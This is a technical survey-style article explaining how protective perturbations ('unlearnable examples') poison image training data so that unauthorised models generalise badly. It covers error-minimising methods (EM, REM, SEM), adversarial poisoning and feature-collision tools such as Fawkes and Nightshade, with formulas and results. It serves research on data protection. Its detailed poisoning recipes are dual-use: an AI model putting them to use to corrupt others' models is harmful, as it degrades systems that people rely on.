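# How protective perturbations on training data work: error-minimising and error-maximising noise, shortcuts, feature dissimilarity and feature collision

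## What protective perturbations are and how the methods are grouped

A protective perturbation is a small change that a data owner makes to images, text or other data before releasing them, so that models trained on the changed data perform badly on ordinary data. The change should be too slight for a person to notice, so a photograph can still serve as a profile picture, but a company that scrapes thousands of such photographs gains little by training on them. Most of the field now calls such data "unlearnable examples", a name introduced by Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) in *Unlearnable Examples*. The terms "availability attacks", "generalisation attacks" and "delusive attacks" in other papers mean much the same thing. "Availability poisoning" is a wider term for any alteration of training data that lowers a model's accuracy in general, whoever makes it and for whatever reason. Until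 2023 almost all the work on unlearnable examples dealt with images, according to Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*. Images still dominate, though researchers have since tried text, audio, brain recordings and 3D point clouds.

A backdoor also alters training data, but it leaves the model accurate on clean inputs and causes errors only when a planted trigger appears, so it does not protect the data. A test-time adversarial example is an input that an attacker perturbs so that an already trained model misclassifies it, and it does not affect training.

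### The protector and the trainer

The protector owns the data and adds the perturbation once, before release, and afterwards can neither change it nor interfere with training. The trainer collects the data and trains a model on it without permission. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey; Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the trainer full control of the model's architecture, starting parameters and training procedure. The trainer does not have the original images or the perturbations, as *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) specifies, but still has the advantage of moving second. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the trainer can compress, restore or filter the released data, possibly knowing exactly which protection method was used, and the protector cannot then recompute the perturbation.

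The protector succeeds if the trained model has low clean test accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed images that were not in the training set. Most papers report it for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A standard network trained on the unperturbed images classifies about 94% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues define ideal protection as keeping the model's usefulness on clean test data at or below some small value τ, with probability at least 1 − α, whatever training algorithm the trainer picks. Nobody can try every algorithm, so researchers estimate τ from a handful of networks and training recipes. A reported accuracy of 10% has therefore been shown only for the networks and recipes tested.

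Papers also differ on how much of the training data the protector controls. Huang and colleagues assume a protector who can perturb only their own portion, yet in their first experiments they perturb the whole training set. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, also perturb the whole set, with a social media company in mind that could perturb every picture it serves. Fowl and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images did about as well as if the trainer had thrown the perturbed images away, and Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that partial perturbation cannot lower overall accuracy by much. One owner among thousands can therefore hope to prevent the trainer from benefiting from their data, but is unlikely to spoil the model. Face recognition is more promising for a single owner, because one person's photographs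 make up a whole class and the accuracy that matters is the accuracy on that person.

### How a protector computes a perturbation

An image classifier turns pixel values into a probability for each class. Its loss on an image measures how wrong its prediction is. With the usual cross-entropy loss, giving the correct label a probability of 0.9 results in a loss of about 0.1, and giving it 0.01 results in a loss of about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss using the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. Each training step shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of images.

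The same calculation works for pixels. With the parameters held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows which way to change each pixel value to raise or lower the loss. This requires a model, and the protector does not have the trainer's. In most methods, the protector therefore trains or downloads a surrogate model and hopes that the perturbation will also work on a network of another design. Some methods target the surrogate's representation of the image rather than its final output. This representation is the vector of features computed just before the classification layer. In ResNet-18, which many of these papers use for testing, the vector has 512 entries. Images that the network treats as similar have representations that lie close together.

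The perturbation budget ε limits how much an image may change. For a perturbation δ, the usual condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, which means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. The figure comes from work on adversarial examples, where changes this small are treated as imperceptible. Some methods instead limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. CUDA, a method that blurs the images, originally had no fixed budget, so Liu and colleagues added a version limited to 8/255 for a fair comparison. The size of a perturbation has little effect by itself. In a CIFAR-10 test by Fowl and colleagues, random noise within the 8/255 budget lowered clean accuracy only from 94.6% to 90.5%.

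To find an effective δ inside the budget, most protectors use projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it as a way of attacking finished models. One step is

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ; x′, y) ) )

Here L(θ; x′, y) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on the current image x′ with label y, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly the step size α. The projection Π then returns any value more than ε from the original to that limit. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. This rule raises the loss. Huang and colleagues lower it by replacing the plus with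 a minus.

A perturbation can be made for one image or for a whole class. Sample-wise noise gives each image xᵢ its own δᵢ, so CIFAR-10's training set needs 50,000 of them. Class-wise noise adds the same δ to every image with a given label, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten, and the owner can add them to new images without further computation. However, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern repeated on thousands of images is easier to discover. They also think the two forms act on a model differently, because class-wise noise is a direct clue to the label, while sample-wise noise has no such obvious link to it.

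### The objective that nobody can solve directly

What the protector would like to solve is an optimisation problem with two levels. In the form that Fowl and colleagues give it, with the notation slightly simplified, it reads:

choose δ to maximise the average of L(θ(δ); x, y) over clean data (x, y),

where θ(δ) is the θ that minimises Σᵢ L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), and every δᵢ stays within the budget.

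The second line describes the trainer fitting the model to the perturbed images. The first line describes the protector's aim, which is to make the resulting parameters have a high loss on clean images. The x in the first line has no δ added to it, so the perturbation can raise the clean loss only by changing the parameters that the trainer ends up with.

The problem is workable for simple models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach to 2012, when Biggio and co-authors used it to degrade support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose training problem has an exact solution. Others did the same for several kinds of linear regression.

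For deep networks, improving δ step by step is harder, because the protector has to know how θ(δ) would shift if one pixel changed, and θ(δ) is the product of an entire training run. The direct way is to unroll the run, which means recording every training step and carrying the gradient back through all of them for each update of δ. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) put the full length at about 100,000 steps in their setting, and unrolled two. Earlier theory gave some support for stopping so early, since it suggested that the first few steps supply most of the gradient and that numerical error grows with each further step. They still needed 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training, because perturbations fitted to one network at one stage failed to steer newly initialised ones. According to *Witches' Brew* (2020), this takes as much computation as 8,640 epochs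 of normal training, an epoch being one pass through the data. *MetaPoison* aimed only to make a model misclassify one chosen image, which is a smaller aim than lowering its accuracy everywhere.

The other difficulty is that the protector does not know the trainer's architecture, random starting parameters or random batch order, and more computing power would not change this. There is therefore no single θ(δ) to differentiate, and a perfect solution for the protector's own network could work poorly on the trainer's.

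Every method for deep networks therefore optimises an easier substitute objective, and the evidence that clean accuracy falls comes from experiment. Fowl and colleagues train one network on clean data, freeze it, and run PGD against it. Huang and colleagues keep training a surrogate network, but they optimise both the noise and the network's parameters to lower the same loss, which seems the opposite of what the protector wants. A substitute closer to the ideal objective is not necessarily better. Fowl and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, including an adaptation of *Witches' Brew* that matches gradients to approximate the two-level problem itself. Their own method reduced clean accuracy to 6% and Huang and colleagues' noise reduced it to 20%, while the *Witches' Brew* adaptation left it at 54%.

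### Five groups of methods

In a systematisation published in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues sort these substitutes by what the protector works on into three families, which contain five groups in total.

Error-based methods perturb the training data to raise or lower the surrogate's loss. Adversarial poisoning (AP), from Fowl and colleagues, raises it, as does NTGA, which uses a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks train. Error-minimising noise (EM), from Huang and colleagues, lowers the loss. So does REM, a version of EM designed to withstand adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs the inputs afresh at each step. PIL, from Liu and colleagues, also lowers the loss, using a surrogate with a single linear layer.

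In distribution-based methods, the protector uses a set procedure or statistics of the data, rather than gradients, to build a pattern that correlates with the label. LSP synthesises noise that a linear classifier can separate by class, AR generates noise with a simple process in which each pixel depends on its neighbours, OPS changes one pixel per image, and CUDA blurs each class with its own filter. Zhang and colleagues call these patterns shortcuts.

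Representation-based methods perturb an image to move its representation. Feature dissimilarity methods move it away from its original position, as in 14A and Deep Hiding, or away from the centre of its class, as in EntF-push. Feature collision methods move it towards a target. Fawkes shifts photographs of one person's face towards another person's, Glaze shifts an artist's pictures towards a different style, and EntF-pull shifts training images towards the centre of another class. Nightshade uses collisions to corrupt what an image generator learns about a particular prompt.

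In the table, Φ(x) stands for the representation of x, and T for the target.

| Group | What the protector optimises | Surrogate needed? | Labels needed? | Target needed? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising | Higher loss on the correct label, or lower loss on a wrong one | Yes | Yes, for classifiers | Only a wrong label, in some variants | AP, NTGA |
| Error-minimising | Lower loss on the correct label | Yes | Usually | No | EM, REM, PIL |
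| Shortcut | No surrogate loss; a pattern tied to the label | No | Yes, for classifiers | No | LSP, AR, OPS, CUDA |
| Feature dissimilarity | Greater distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x) | Yes, to compute Φ | Usually not; EntF-push uses them | No | 14A, Deep Hiding, EntF-push |
| Feature collision | Smaller distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(T) | Yes, to compute Φ | A rough category is often enough | Yes | Fawkes, Glaze, Nightshade, EntF-pull |

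Some methods fit their group badly. Zhang and colleagues define error-maximising noise with a surrogate that keeps training on the perturbed data, but the network in AP never changes. They list Unlearnable Clusters as error-minimising, though it needs no labels and moves images towards the wrong cluster centres in representation space, which seems a lot like feature collision. Methods in the same group can also need very different amounts of compute. Liu and colleagues report that REM takes more than 15 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10, while PIL takes less than one GPU-minute.

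Other surveys group the methods differently. Li and colleagues sort them by purpose, data type, task, whether they need a surrogate or labels, and whether a fixed budget applies. They then sort them again by whether the information that guides the perturbation comes from the input, the features, the model's parameters or a mixture. Under this second scheme, EM is in the same class as OPS and CUDA, and Unlearnable Clusters is in the same class as EntF. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, put AP and EM together and give Glaze and Nightshade their own class because those two act against image generators.

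The five groups sort methods by how they build a perturbation, but methods built in different ways may have the same effect on the model. Yu (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, examined the perturbations that existing attacks produce and found them almost linearly separable, meaning that a single linear layer can nearly always predict the label from the perturbation alone. Yu concluded that the perturbations work as shortcuts, in that the model learns this easy pattern, which is missing from clean data. Liu and colleagues later reported that existing methods make deep networks behave more like linear ones, though nobody designed them to do so.

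"Shortcut" has two meanings in this literature. Zhang and colleagues use it for a pattern made without gradients, while Yu uses it to explain what the model picks up in training. In Yu's sense, EM noise may be just as much a shortcut as one altered pixel, even though making it takes a surrogate model and many rounds of PGD. Researchers still dispute how many of the five groups Yu's explanation covers.

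## Error-minimising perturbations

Error-minimising noise (EM) makes a training image easier to classify. Huang and colleagues reasoned that a network learns most from the examples it gets wrong, so an image whose loss is already close to zero should have little effect on it.

### How the noise is made

With θ for the surrogate's parameters, the objective is:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ min over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

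Papers call this a min-min problem, in which the inner minimisation changes the pixels and the outer one changes the network. Adversarial training is a min-max problem because its inner step raises the loss.

Huang and colleagues alternate between the two, using a ResNet-18 as the surrogate:

1. Train the surrogate for M steps on images that carry the current noise. M is 10 for CIFAR-10, 20 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 100 for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger.
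2. Hold the surrogate fixed, go through the training set and update the noise with PGD steps that lower the loss. For sample-wise noise, each image gets 20 steps of size ε/10, so a pixel value can travel from its original level to the limit in ten.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed images. Stop if it is below a threshold λ, which is 1% for sample-wise and 10% for class-wise noise. Otherwise go back to the first step.

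According to Huang and colleagues, the noise is effective only if M is small. This is probably because a surrogate trained for long between noise updates would learn to classify the images by their real content. The loss would then be low before the noise contributed anything, so PGD would have little gradient to follow.

Class-wise noise uses one perturbation δ for each class, which the procedure updates one image at a time. For the class "cat", it adds the current δ to a cat picture, takes one PGD step, clips the result to the budget and carries the new δ over to the next cat picture. Huang and colleagues take only one step per image so that the noise does not overfit to any one picture. They compute the patterns from just 20% of the training set, then add them to all of it. Generating the noise this way takes about 10% of the time needed to train one ordinary model, compared with 60% for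 sample-wise noise.

### What a low loss explains

Suppose the surrogate gives the correct class of a photograph a probability of 0.6. The cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's raw score for the correct class is the probability minus one, here −0.4. For each wrong class, the gradient is that class's probability, and these add up to 0.4. The gradient for every weight is computed from these score gradients. If noise raises the correct class's probability to 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.01 and the gradient for the correct class's score shrinks in magnitude from 0.4 to 0.01. Other things being equal, the photograph now moves the weights about a fortieth as far.

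This would explain why perturbed images add little when the trainer mixes them with clean ones. The explanation is less convincing when every image carries noise. The trainer's network starts from random parameters and gives each of ten classes a probability of roughly 0.1, so the loss starts at about 2.3 and the factor at about 0.9. The noise was fitted to a different network, so it does little to change these values. Early training steps are therefore large, and the network has to learn something before its training loss can become small.

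With class-wise noise, the network fairly clearly learns the noise pattern itself, which is enough to label the training set. Two of Huang and colleagues' experiments support this. In the first, they gave each class its own pattern of unoptimised random noise. This also stopped the network from learning useful features, but only after about the 15th epoch, so stopping training early could still produce a useful model. EM noise kept clean test accuracy below 23% throughout training. In the second, they took clean test images and added the noise of a different class. When at least 80% of the training images had carried EM noise, the network assigned more than 75% of these test images to the noise's class, which it would not do if it had merely found nothing to learn.

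Huang and colleagues see no such link to the label in sample-wise noise, so they use the low-loss account instead. But the problem of the random starting point applies here too, and Yu's finding of near linear separability suggests that there is a link.

### Results on image classification

The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 when all training images carry EM noise. SVHN is a dataset of house-number digits. The budget is 8/255, except on the ImageNet subset, where it is 16/255.

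| Dataset | Classes | Sample-wise: clean training | Sample-wise: EM | Class-wise: clean training | Class-wise: EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 96.02 | 8.22 | 95.98 | 9.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.77 | 19.93 | 94.95 | 16.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.96 | 14.81 | 70.50 | 3.95 |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 60.42 | 12.20 | 76.52 | 2.70 |

The two clean figures for ImageNet differ because Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of the subset in the sample-wise experiment, to save computation. Class-wise noise brings accuracy close to guessing on most of these datasets. Sample-wise noise is weaker on the 100-class datasets, where accuracy is still 12% to 15%, compared with 1% for guessing.

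Noise made with ResNet-18 also works on other architectures. On CIFAR-10, class-wise noise reduced test accuracy to 13.45% for ResNet-50, 14.71% for DenseNet-121 and 16.93% for VGG-11. VGG-11, an older design that lacks the other networks' skip connections, was the most resistant to sample-wise noise, with test accuracies of 29.00% on CIFAR-10 and 35.91% on SVHN.

The protector can also compute class-wise noise from other people's pictures. Huang and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10's size and paired classes that look alike, such as ox with deer and zebra with horse. The resulting noise reduced three networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to around 10%, though the networks learned some useful features in the first epoch. For someone with few photographs of their own, being able to use other people's may matter more than the accuracy figures in the table.

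The noise also does not have to cover the whole image or be the same for everyone. A 16 × 16 patch of class-wise noise at a random position in each 32 × 32 image left accuracy at 19.19%, but an 8 × 8 patch was too small and left it at 87.23%. Accuracy was 25.41% when each image randomly received one of two separately generated sets of class-wise noise, as might happen if two groups of users protected their pictures independently. Sample-wise noise is more fragile than class-wise noise. With Mixup, a common augmentation that blends random pairs of images and their labels, accuracy rises to 58.51% for sample-wise noise but only to 17.63% for class-wise noise.

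### Face recognition and face verification

Huang and colleagues also tested a case closer to the intended use. They picked 50 of the 10,575 people in WebFace, a collection of face photographs, to represent users who do not want to be recognised. These users had no access to the rest of WebFace, so the researchers generated the noise using a ResNet-18 and photographs of 100 people from another collection, CelebA. The trainer then trained an Inception-ResNet, a different architecture, on WebFace with the 50 users' pictures perturbed and everyone else's clean.

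On clean test photographs, the model identified the protected users 16% of the time and the others 86% of the time. So a few dozen people can protect themselves from this kind of system without anyone else taking part.

Face verification gave a less encouraging result. A verification system computes a representation of each of two photographs and decides from their similarity whether they show the same person, rather than choosing a name from a list. Huang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a matching pair gets a higher similarity score than a non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5. With 50 people protected, the AUC was lower for them than for the others, but the system still verified them well. The network had learned from the 10,525 unprotected people how to represent faces in general, and it could apply this to faces it had not learned to name. According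 to earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, 2,622 people are enough to train a good face representation.

Perturbing all of WebFace lowered the AUC from 0.9975 to 0.5321 on a separate set of test faces. But this requires the cooperation of everybody in the dataset, or of the company that hosts it. An individual's noise can keep their name from becoming a class the model recognises, but it cannot stop someone from comparing a new photograph of them with an old one. A system that has to recognise people who were not in its training data would probably work by comparison.

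### Noise from a fixed surrogate

A simpler version skips the alternation. As in adversarial poisoning (AP), the protector runs PGD against a frozen classifier trained on clean data, but here to lower the loss:

min over δ of L(θ₀; x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and θ₀ fixed

The result is called a hypocritical perturbation, a name from *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020). They showed that adding such perturbations to test data, rather than training data, can make a bad model look good in evaluation. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with 90% noisy labels scored 9.8% on clean test images and 100% on perturbed ones.

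A year later, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied the effect of perturbing the training data instead. Their theoretical example has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each data point has one strong feature, whose average equals the label, and many weak features, whose averages are only η times the label. Adding noise of size 2η in the direction of the label raises the weak averages from η to 3η times the label. The best classifier for the changed data therefore relies on each weak feature three times as much as it should, and they prove that its error on clean data goes up.

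However, accuracy on clean data falls only slightly in this example, from 92.1% to 89.7% if every feature has a standard deviation of 1, η is 0.01 and there are 10,000 weak features. EM noise lowers a deep network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 75 points. Relying too much on weak but genuine features may be part of the reason, but this model leaves most of that drop unexplained.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, point out that later methods differ from error-minimising noise (EM) mainly in how they prepare the surrogate. EM trains the surrogate on images that already carry noise, and the later methods, described below, also train it adversarially.

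### Why adversarial training undoes the protection

Huang and colleagues already reported that adversarial training, which searches for the worst change within a set radius of each image, overcomes error-minimising noise. A ResNet-18 trained this way on fully perturbed CIFAR-10 reached about 85% accuracy. It still reached 79% when they tripled the noise budget to 24/255, well above what is usually considered invisible, and kept the training radius at 8/255.

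The 2021 paper by Tao and colleagues gives a short proof of why this should happen. A protected image lies within ε of its original, so if the trainer searches for the worst-case loss within a radius of ε around the protected image, the search region includes the original. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss on the original, and making it small on protected data makes the ordinary loss on clean data at least as small. This holds for any perturbation within the budget, whichever objective produced it. The proof guarantees little if the trainer cannot get the worst-case loss down, or if the trainer's radius is smaller than the protector's.

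In practice, a much smaller radius is enough against EM. Fu, He and colleagues (*Robust Unlearnable Examples*, 2022) generated EM noise with a budget of 8/255 and varied the radius of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 13.20% with ordinary training, 22.08% at a radius of 1/255, 71.43% at 2/255 and 88.62% at 4/255. Adversarial training on clean images gave 89.51% at 4/255, so the noise had almost no effect at that radius. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was already 71.47% at a radius of 1/255, compared with 71.90% on clean data.

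To find out why, Fu and colleagues plotted the training loss. With EM noise, the loss stayed close to zero in ordinary training, but as the adversarial training radius grew, it came to follow the same curve as the loss on clean data. EM places an image at a point where the surrogate's loss is low, but the objective does not require the loss to be low at neighbouring points, which are the ones used in adversarial training.

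Adversarial training lowers accuracy and requires more computation. Fu and colleagues' model had 94.66% accuracy after ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10, 89.51% after adversarial training at 4/255 and 84.79% at 8/255. Plain EM noise can thus still reduce a determined trainer's accuracy by five or six points, much less than the protector hoped for.

The noise can also undermine adversarial training used for its original purpose, which is to get a model that withstands perturbed inputs at test time. In a two-class example like the one above, Tao and colleagues (2022) prove that adversarial training with radius ε on hypocritical data gives the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data. That classifier is accurate on clean inputs but fails on perturbed ones. A radius of 2ε is always enough to prevent this, and they recommend about 1.5ε to 1.75ε in practice. The best surrogate for this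 attack was adversarially trained with a small radius of 0.25ε. The attack does not help a protector who wants low clean accuracy, but it shows that adversarial training does not remove every effect of the noise.

### Robust error-minimising noise

Fu and colleagues responded by making the protector plan for the trainer's search. Robust error-minimising noise (REM) has three nested levels:

min over θ of the average of [ min over δᵘ of max over δᵃ of L(θ; x + δᵘ + δᵃ, y) ], with ‖δᵘ‖∞ ≤ ρᵤ and ‖δᵃ‖∞ ≤ ρₐ

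The protective noise is δᵘ, and δᵃ is the change that an adversarial trainer would add to it. The protector chooses δᵘ so that the loss stays low even after the worst δᵃ.

This can work only if ρᵤ is larger than ρₐ. Otherwise δᵃ can equal −δᵘ, which cancels the noise and restores the original image, so the worst-case loss can never be lower than the loss on the original. Tao and colleagues use the same fact in their proof. Fu and colleagues therefore set ρᵤ to 8/255 and ρₐ to at most 4/255, and recommend a ratio of about two to one. REM is not designed to resist a trainer whose adversarial perturbations are as large as the protector's noise.

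The three-level objective failed on its own. At a training radius of 2/255, the trainer's model reached about 91.7% accuracy, nearly the same as on clean data, because the random crops and flips standard in image training made the noise ineffective. Fu and colleagues then optimised the noise over several random crops and flips of each image and averaged the gradients, a technique called expectation over transformation. With this addition, accuracy fell to between 25% and 31%.

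REM noise built for a radius of 4/255 limited accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.16% under adversarial training at that radius, compared with 88.62% for EM noise. Accuracy was 27.10% on CIFAR-100 and 41.66% on the ImageNet subset, compared with 64.50% and 66.62% for clean data. However, the protector has to guess the trainer's radius. Noise built for 2/255 left accuracy at 75.14% when the trainer used 4/255. Noise built for the larger radius protects less well against ordinary training, where it leaves accuracy at 27.09%, about twice as high as with EM noise.

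REM noise also takes longer to generate than EM noise. For CIFAR-10 on one V100 graphics card, Fu and colleagues report 22.6 hours for REM and 0.4 hours for EM. Most of the difference comes from REM's nested search. EM takes ten gradient steps for a batch of images. REM also takes ten, but for each step it draws five random crops and flips, and for each of those it runs a ten-step search for the worst δᵃ. REM therefore needs about 550 gradient computations where EM needs ten. For the ImageNet subset, REM took 51.2 hours on four cards.

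### Removing the adversary from the noise step

In REM, the protector uses the adversarial change δᵃ when updating both the surrogate and the noise. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed it from each update in turn. With δᵃ in both, an adversarially trained model reached 46.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing it from the surrogate's training raised accuracy to 88.28%, so the protection was gone. Removing it from the noise update lowered accuracy to 37.90%, so the most computationally demanding part of REM had been making the noise less effective.

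They also saved surrogates and noise from different stages of a REM run and measured how well each withstood adversarial changes. The final protection correlated strongly with the surrogate's robustness (r = 0.95) and moderately and negatively with the noise's robustness (r = −0.58). To explain this, they hypothesise that worst-case changes are all rather alike, so the noise overfits to them and fails when the trainer's model produces different ones.

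Stable error-minimising noise (SEM) therefore keeps adversarial training for the surrogate but replaces δᵃ in the noise step with a random change δʳ:

lower L(θ; t(x + δᵘ) + δʳ, y) by changing δᵘ, with δʳ drawn uniformly from [−ρᵣ, ρᵣ]

Here t is a random crop or flip. Drawing a random number takes far less computation than a ten-step search, and generation time for CIFAR-10 fell from 22 hours to 6. Accuracy after adversarial training at 4/255 fell to between 30% and 32% across runs. About eight points of the improvement come from the random changes, and the rest comes from dropping the adversarial changes.

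Liu, Xu and colleagues describe the loss from a wrong guess of the trainer's radius as slight, but in one case they report a large loss. When the trainer used a radius of 4/255, noise made with a random radius of 4/255 left accuracy at 31.92%, compared with 62.09% for 3/255 and 35.63% for 2/255. There is no obvious reason for 3/255 to do so much worse than the values on either side of it. Results may vary a lot from one run to another, in which case small differences between these methods would be weak evidence that one is better.

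The same year, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, arrived at a similar design by another route. Their method is called min-max-min. The protector first finds δᵘ by ordinary loss minimisation on the current surrogate, with no adversary involved, and then trains the surrogate adversarially on the perturbed images. The surrogate's training objective has an extra term,

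(1/K) Σₖ ( f(x)[k] − 1/K )²

where K is the number of classes and f(x)[k] is the probability that the surrogate gives class k for the clean image x. The term is zero when the surrogate gives every class the same probability. It pushes the surrogate towards guessing on clean images, which is how the protector would like the trainer's model to behave. Fang and colleagues added it after noticing that REM's surrogate becomes quite accurate on clean images while the noise is being made.

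The table below compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a noise budget of 8/255. Each column is a radius of the trainer's search, where 0 means ordinary training, and the entries are clean test accuracy in per cent. For every method except EM, the protector built the noise for a radius of 4/255.

| Training data | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 94.7 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 90.9 | 89.5 |
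| EM | 13.2 | 22.1 | 71.4 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| REM | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 35.8 | 48.2 |
| SEM | 10.5 | 12.2 | 21.7 | 23.4 | 31.9 |
| Min-max-min | 12.7 | 14.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 | 23.1 |

The two 2024 papers give different reasons why REM falls short. Fang and colleagues argue that its surrogate is not robust, because the protective noise is larger than the adversarial change and so the surrogate is trained on much the same inputs as in EM. Liu, Xu and colleagues find that whatever protection REM offers comes from its surrogate's robustness. The measurements support the second view, since REM gives no protection without adversarial training of the surrogate. But both papers lead to the same method, which trains the surrogate adversarially and keeps the adversary out of the noise step. REM with only this change gave 37.90%, and min-max-min gives 23.12%. The term for guessing on clean images may account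 for much of that gap, though the two implementations also differ in other ways.

### Where the robust versions still fail

The protection from all these robust methods depends heavily on the architecture of the model trained on the data. With noise from a ResNet-18 surrogate and adversarial training at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 reached 81.48% accuracy under REM, 77.85% under SEM and 72.42% under min-max-min. Its accuracy on clean data was 83.27%. VGG-16 reached 65.23%, 44.37% and 37.78% under the same three methods. On CIFAR-100, VGG-16 was as accurate with SEM noise as without it. Fu and colleagues suspect that DenseNet-121 is hard to train adversarially, since it also does worse than the other residual-style networks on clean data.

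The protection also depends on the surrogate. Fang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with four surrogates and averaged the accuracy over five trainer networks. Average accuracy was 34.26% with a ResNet-18 surrogate and 64.33% with a VGG-16. A trainer who tries several architectures and keeps the best therefore has a good chance of recovering most of the accuracy, even against the strongest of these methods.

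Plain EM noise did remain effective under adversarial training in one experiment on faces. Liu, Xu and colleagues used photographs of ten people from the FaceScrub dataset, with 1,020 training images in all. Accuracy was 8.89% with ordinary training and stayed below 20% at every adversarial radius up to 4/255. At 4/255, training on clean data gave 50.56%. They do not explain why the noise worked on faces but not on CIFAR-10. With so few training images and only 180 test images, it would be rash to conclude that EM noise protects faces from adversarial training in general.

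### Transfer and later variants

Other successors to EM are meant to make the noise work in more situations. According to Zhang and colleagues, transferable unlearnable examples (TUE) are designed so that the noise still works when the trainer uses a different training method or the protector moves it to another dataset. Zhang and colleagues list results only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fang and colleagues cite the TUE paper as evidence that noise designed purely around a network's features, without labels, protects poorly against classifiers.

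To handle uncertainty about the trainer, Self-Ensemble Protection computes the noise against several checkpoints saved during one training run, which takes less computation than using several separate surrogates. SAPA (sharpness-aware data poisoning attack) searches for noise that still works when the trained parameters come out slightly different. LearnabilityLock makes the perturbation invertible so the owner can remove it for authorised users. Some other variants have certified bounds, and others target trainers who start from a pretrained model.

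Researchers have extended error minimisation beyond images more than they have error maximisation, with versions for text, speech, music and video. The objective needs only a loss and some part of the input that the protector can change. However, an audible click or an odd word is harder to hide than a 3% shift in a pixel's colour.

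## Error-maximising perturbations

Error-maximising noise changes an image so that a surrogate network misclassifies it, as a test-time adversarial attack does. In adversarial poisoning (AP), the best-known method of this group, the protector then releases the misclassified images with their correct labels for training.

It is less obvious why error-maximising noise would work than why error-minimising noise (EM) does. A misclassified image has a high loss and so a large gradient, and by the reasoning of Huang and colleagues a network should learn a lot from it. The network does learn a lot from such images, but much of what it learns is wrong.

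### How adversarial poisoning works

Fowl and colleagues train a surrogate on clean data and freeze its parameters at θ₀. In the untargeted form of AP, they then look for

max over δ of Σᵢ L(θ₀; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

This raises the loss on the correct label and leaves open which wrong class the surrogate ends up choosing. The class-targeted form fixes the wrong class in advance:

min over δ of Σᵢ L(θ₀; xᵢ + δᵢ, g(yᵢ)), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

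Here g is a permutation that maps every class to a different one. The permutation used adds three to the label number, so on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes (class 0) move towards cats (class 3), and cats towards frogs (class 6).

Either form takes 250 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) per image. Because the surrogate never changes, each image's perturbation is independent of the others, and the protector can add new images without redoing the old ones. The method is also fairly quick, taking about half an hour in a comparison cited by Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*.

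The 2026 systematisation by Zhang and colleagues gives a different objective for the whole group:

max over δ of min over θ of Σᵢ L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

A solution to this problem would be a set of images that no network can fit, so the training loss would stay high. AP does not solve it, because it keeps θ fixed, and its images are easy to fit. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained networks on 25 perturbed versions of CIFAR-10, including several made with AP. The training loss fell below 0.5 on all of them, usually within ten epochs, so a trainer who watched only that loss would not notice a problem.

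### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

In the paper that introduced error-minimising noise (EM), Huang and colleagues also tried error-maximising noise. They dismissed the sample-wise form because a ResNet-18 could still learn CIFAR-10 from the perturbed images. Later the same year, Fowl and colleagues reported that sample-wise error-maximising noise reduced clean accuracy to 6.25%, against 19.85% for EM. Both groups used a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on clean images.

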